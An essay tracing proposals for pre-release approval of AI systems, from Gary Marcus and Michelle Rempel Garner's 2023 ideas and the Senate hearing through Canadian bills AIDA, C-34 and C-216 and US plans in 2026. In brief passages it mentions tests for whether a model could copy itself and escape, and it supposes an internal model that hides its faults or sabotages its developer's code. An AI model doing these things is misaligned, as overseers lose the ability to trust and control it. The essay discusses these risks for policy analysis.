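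Altman's proposals sounded similar. He wanted an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take licences away, safety tests that models must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Graham asked Marcus whether he also supported a licensing agency, and Marcus said "Absolutely". Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

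Marcus and Altman agreed on less than it seemed. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. Under his plan, a company could have released another chatbot like Bing's without a licence. Marcus wanted a review for any product that would reach a huge number of people, however limited its abilities.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to say which abilities should require a licence, and Altman suggested, as a first thought, the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs. Marcus and Rempel Garner had written in February that chatbots could already do this, so if they were right, Altman's licensing scheme would have had to start at once.

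Marcus's test also had a gap, because a rule based on audience size could miss software that is dangerous even with few users. Altman's rule might catch such software. Marcus told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model act on the internet, and that an outside agency should have to be satisfied about its security before release. But he gave no sign that Auto-GPT had anything like 100 million users.

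Altman also argued for early release. He said that people and institutions need experience with AI while it is still weak, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. He said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release and had spent some of that time "deciding also what the standards were going to be". This showed some care, but it also meant that OpenAI chose the standards for judging its own model. An outside reviewer could have applied an independent standard without forcing OpenAI to keep the model secret.

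### What happened to the word "pause"

Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported the March letter. Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and that the moratorium to focus on was one on deployment "until we have good safety cases". He would have lifted the pause when companies could show that their systems were safe, whereas Rempel Garner, in her speech, would have lifted it once a regulatory process existed.

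Altman opposed a fixed-length pause, asking what would happen when the six months ran out, and wanted standards that a model must meet. His objection applies to the letter but hardly to Marcus, who had not named a length and also wanted companies to meet a standard.

Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead, because he said regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said they can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps, such as how to deal with large volumes of misinformation. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did.

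Blumenthal then warned that the rest of the world would not wait and that a flat stop would mean "sticking our head in the sand". Marcus replied that he was not pressing for any sort of pause. He said that research had to continue to keep up with foreign rivals, but that companies could find problems sooner by releasing a system to a million or 10 million people rather than 100 million or a billion. Senator Cory Booker then said that nobody was going to pause, and Marcus agreed that it was not realistic. Marcus immediately explained why he had signed the March letter, so he probably meant a pause in training. Even so, within a few minutes the senators had heard him support a moratorium on deployment and then decline to argue for a pause.

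This left a limit on scale. The essay had given only an example of a release that was too large, a chatbot rolled out to hundreds of millions of customers, and Marcus had now added sizes he would allow. Such a limit would answer much of Altman's case for early release, because a company can learn a lot from 10 million users. It would be harder to apply to a product that grew as fast as ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to turn people away while it waited for approval.

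### Marcus's warning in June

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that oversees it. He feared rules that achieved little but were so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Blumenthal said Congress could create ten agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

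Three weeks later, in *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus was pleased that Altman had supported an international agency and that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was calling for something similar. But his main concern had become how often governments met technology executives without independent scientists present, which alarmed him. He and Rempel Garner had argued in February that companies could not be trusted to police themselves, and he now argued, on his own, that they should not write the government's rules either.

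Many people were asking whether Altman sincerely wanted regulation. Marcus, who had sat beside him, thought he was at least partly sincere but said it did not matter. As Marcus understood it, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models as it pleased, so it could race ahead even if Altman wanted to slow down. At a minimum, Marcus wanted governments to approve large-scale deployments only after the benefits were shown to outweigh the risks, and to require independent audits afterwards.

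A reader replied that engineers in nuclear power, railways and aerospace already have to produce a safety case before anyone may use their systems. The reader doubted that any large language model could pass that test, because nobody really understands how these models work. Marcus's wording was less strict, requiring only that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Marcus's limit on scale also offered some protection against regulatory capture, because few small companies have 100 million users. But in his written answers to the senators on 13 June, he proposed mandatory licensing and watermarking for all deployed generative AI systems, so that investigators could trace harm to its source. These requirements would apply to a start-up with a thousand customers as well as to Microsoft, and he did not say how he would keep the cost from driving the start-up out of the market.

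## What became of the proposal after 2023

By December 2026, neither the Canadian Parliament nor the US Congress had passed a law requiring companies to wait for approval before releasing a new AI system to the public. Canada had not passed AIDA, the AI part of Bill C-27, either. Rempel Garner asked the government to shelve AIDA in April 2023. Four days later, the bill reached the House industry committee, which began studying it that September.

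In November 2023 the government proposed amendments to AIDA. According to Baker McKenzie's *An election is looming* (2025), these would have made clear that the bill applied to general-purpose systems, named several classes of high-impact system and moved some of the minister's oversight to a commissioner. The first change would have settled whether the bill covered chatbots. None of the changes the article lists would have made a company wait for outside approval.

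The amendments came late. In October 2024 Bernard Généreux, a Conservative on the committee, counted roughly 250, including 55 from the government that had written the bill. His speech is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #352 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024). He also said that the Liberals had held up the bill by insisting on a new tribunal, which was part of the bill's privacy section. If he was right, AIDA was delayed by a dispute that had little to do with AI, which supports Rempel Garner's complaint that C-27 was really two bills.

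The committee stopped work on the bill that autumn and did not plan to resume until at least February 2025, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. On 6 January 2025, before work had resumed, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general agreed to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ended the session and, as Fasken (2025) explained, terminated every bill that had not received royal assent.

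The next government was less interested in an AI law. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, 2025). He also said that C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it (BetaKit, *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*). His advisers disagreed about what should replace it, with industry groups wanting light regulation and academics wanting legislation immediately (Hemmadi, *Canada's AI task force is split*, 2026). The national strategy of June 2026 was closer to the industry's view. It planned no AI-specific regulation and relied on new privacy rules and an online safety bill (Geist, *AI for All, Details to Follow*, 2026).

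### A duty instead of a permit

That online safety bill, C-34, was before Parliament by 10 June 2026. It covers social media services and AI chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) explains that chatbot companies would have a "duty to act responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, have emergency measures for crises, build in protections for children, and publish a plan showing how they had met their obligations.

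In its announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) said the bill would make these services responsible for "addressing harm before it occurs". The government's description of the bill includes no requirement that companies get permission before releasing a product, although the goal of acting before harm occurs sounds like what Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted.

Under C-34, Microsoft could have launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023 just as it did. It would have had to look for risks and reduce them, and a regulator could have audited it, ordered changes and fined it. But the regulator would have had to find that Microsoft had failed in its duty, whereas the essay's proposal would have required Microsoft to show that the chatbot was safe while it was still in trials. C-34 also may not cover what happened to Roose, because telling a married man to leave his wife does not obviously fit any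 of the bill's seven types of harmful content, which include incitement to violence and material that induces a child to self-harm. The regulator would probably have to classify it as harmful behaviour.

The duty has an advantage over approval because it would apply to every new version of a product that changes as often as Bing's chatbot did. A country could also require both, as with medicines, which need approval before sale and monitoring afterwards.

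Two safety advocates welcomed the bill with reservations in rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on details still to be worked out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

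A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. In September 2026 Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10 million or three percent of global revenue. A company would need revenue of about $67 billion to face a fine of $2 billion, so fines in the billions are realistic only for the very largest firms. The commission would also oversee private-sector privacy under a data protection bill that Solomon had tabled in June. The Logic (2026) reported that he thought the government now had the tools to address public distrust of AI.

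Later in September, Solomon said he had talked to other G7 countries about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Marcus and Reuel had proposed an international agency in 2023, but there is no evidence that Solomon took the idea from them or that the February essay influenced C-34.

### Rempel Garner since 2024

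It is unclear whether Rempel Garner still supports a deployment pause. She is not known to have repeated or withdrawn the proposal between 2024 and 2026, and she did not mention it on several occasions when it would have been relevant.

Rempel Garner spoke in a debate on facial recognition in October 2024. She complained that a shopping centre could film its customers, build profiles from their biometric data and sell the results, and that C-27 did nothing about it. Members called for a moratorium on some uses of the technology, according to openparliament.ca's summary. Rempel Garner did not ask for one, though she said the recommendations of the committee report under debate should have become law long before. She also objected that C-27 would leave the rules to a "Liberal-controlled regulator" working behind closed doors with big technology companies.

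Rempel Garner's own bills took a different approach. She introduced C-412 in September 2024, but it had not reached second reading when the session ended, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-412* (2024). Her revised version, C-216, introduced in June 2025, would give online operators a duty of care towards children, including over the use of their personal data, and would extend the law on intimate images to AI-generated nudes. In *No Brainer*, she wrote that she had made the duty broad enough to cover future technology. She wanted elected members to decide what the duty required, and she criticised people who wanted "an expensive new regulator with unfettered power" over what adults say online.

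C-216 is closer to C-34 than to the essay's proposal, because both bills put duties on companies whose products people already use. Rempel Garner's distrust of regulators is also hard to reconcile with that proposal, because an authority that can keep a chatbot off the market has more power over it than one that can only fine the company afterwards. She may think AI justifies this power and online speech does not, but the bills do not show whether she does.

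In the summer of 2025, Rempel Garner returned to her December 2022 worry that AI would replace white-collar workers. In an opinion piece that the Western Standard reprinted, she described a lawyer whose clients no longer wanted to pay for junior associates and a consulting firm that had hired none that year. She cited a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. She proposed that Canada admit far fewer temporary foreign workers so that young Canadians could have the entry-level jobs that remained. That might reduce competition for those jobs, but it would not slow the release of the AI software she blamed for the shortage.

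### Marcus's book and a wider test

Marcus kept the idea of review before release and made it part of a longer programme. His book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, makes about eleven policy recommendations by his own count. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the book, he said companies should have to test the risks and benefits of their systems before releasing them widely. But he thought the best thing Congress could do was create a lasting agency, because legislators were too slow to write a new law for each model. He said nobody would want senators to study the charts and decide whether the weight-loss drug Wegovy was safe.

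He also wanted the government to pay for research into other kinds of AI. Investors had put nearly all their money into making language models bigger, which he thought would not fix their weak reasoning. He expected regulation to improve the technology as well as protect the public, because it would give companies a reason to build something more reliable.

Later that year, at the Seattle event where he compared AI to aviation, Marcus said he wanted an "FDA-like approval process" for any new form of AI with considerable risks. A test based on risk could catch dangerous software with few users, which the audience-size threshold he had given the Senate would miss, but someone would have to identify the risk before the review began.

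He gave another reason to act before release when he criticised Meta for making its models freely available. According to GeekWire, he said Meta's executives "decided for all of us" and that China was now using the models. This is one of the strongest arguments for prior approval, because a company can change a chatbot that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A duty like the one in C-34 would come too late for those copies.

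Marcus told the Seattle audience that the change of government in Washington made his proposals unlikely in the near term, and suggested that consumers boycott generative AI until companies improved it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who shared the stage with him, doubted that a boycott would work when Microsoft was putting AI even into Notepad and Paint.

### The American plans of late 2026

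By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing something close to what Marcus had wanted. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, it was one of three major proposals, none of them yet law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

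Schiff's bill and the essay would both have an outside authority decide whether a system can be released, but they differ in which systems they cover. Marcus and Rempel Garner worried about risky systems reaching a huge public, even if those systems were not especially capable. A rule for advanced models might let through a mediocre chatbot that manipulates lonely people if other companies already sell something more capable.

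Amodei's plan starts earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. In 2024 Marcus had told Hendrix that Amodei might be the "worst culprit" in the industry, because Amodei warned that AI might kill everyone and had done nothing to slow the race. The plan at least answers the charge that he had done nothing, though it won't slow the race unless a government adopts it.

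### When companies use models they have not released

Amodei's waiting period exposes a gap in the essay. Marcus and Rempel Garner treated release as dangerous and research as safer. This was reasonable in early 2023, because the harms they described came from ordinary people using chatbots. By 2026, a company could gain a great deal from a model before releasing it. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for a central problem in computer science. That also counts against Marcus's expectation in 2024 that such systems would remain poor at reasoning.

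Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model in January and applies for permission to release it, and the authority takes six months to decide. Under a deployment pause, the company could meanwhile use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. By July, when the authority may be ready to approve the model, the company may already have replaced it internally with one that nobody outside has examined. Under Amodei's plan, the company could not use the January model to help build its successor for the first two or three months, which would give outside testers time to look for problems. Sixty days is not long to study a system that may be hiding its faults, but the testing would at least begin before the company used the model to build the next one.

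The essay did ask for rules on research, and a government could include limits on internal use in them. But the essay cited ethics boards as the precedent for those rules, and a board might never review an AI model that writes code for its developer. If the model sabotaged that code, or somebody stole the model, a ban on public release would not have prevented the harm.

A long deployment pause could even widen the gap. The company and its staff would still benefit from the strongest systems, while the public and most independent researchers would know little about them. Altman's 2023 argument against building powerful systems in secret applies here. Evaluators inside the companies would help, because they could examine a model that hasn't been released to the public.

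The distinction between research and deployment is still useful for harms that arise only when many people use a model. While a model stays in a laboratory, people cannot use it to flood a publisher with stories or spread propaganda around the world, and thousands of teenagers cannot become attached to it. Approval before release also remains the last chance to stop a downloadable model. In these cases the 2023 proposal applies at the right stage, and a rule about training would address the harms only indirectly.

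### The case against prior approval

In June 2026, Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, made the economic case against new AI laws to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2026). He said that international companies launch first where the market is large and the rules are easy to meet. Because Canada is not the most important market, he argued, special Canadian requirements would delay products or keep them out. He also said he had seen contract negotiations stop when the parties could not agree on who would bear the risk under laws like AIDA. He said excessive regulation would lead to "less Canadian participation in AI", not safer AI.

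Sookman was talking about AI regulation in general, but his argument applies more strongly to prior approval, since a company that needs permission cannot launch while it waits. His experience with contracts is weaker evidence, because he attributed the uncertainty C-27 created to nobody knowing what it would regulate, and clearer rules might have caused less trouble. Laidlaw (2026), a law professor at the University of Calgary, told a Senate committee that innovators and investors should have certainty about their obligations. Clear law can provide that, but companies that need approval would still have to wait for a decision.

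Sookman was also open to some rules. He thought caution was warranted for increasingly autonomous systems that could cause a catastrophe, and he was willing to copy American state laws because companies had to comply with them anyway. By that reasoning, if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, Canada could accept American approvals at little extra cost to companies, but it would then depend on a foreign government to judge what was safe for Canadians.

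Approval may also favour large firms, a danger Marcus had described to the Senate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is fair, since Amodei runs one of the companies that could best afford to comply. But a law can exempt small releases and low-risk systems, and leaving the market alone does not protect small firms either. Ewan Reid, who runs a Canadian company that puts AI on spacecraft, told the same committee as Sookman that OpenAI had bought a supplier of training services and closed the service his company relied on, leaving him with no recourse. His models, which have to run on very limited computers in space, would probably not need approval under a rule for mass-market chatbots or the most advanced models.

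The hardest objection to answer is that rules go out of date. AIDA's drafters wrote it before ChatGPT, and the government was still trying to amend it two years later. A law that defines an "advanced" model by what systems can do in 2026 could go out of date in the same way. Marcus would instead give an agency a broad standard, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and let its experts apply it to each new system. Such a standard would last longer than a list of abilities, but it would let officials decide a great deal in private, which Rempel Garner had objected to in AIDA.
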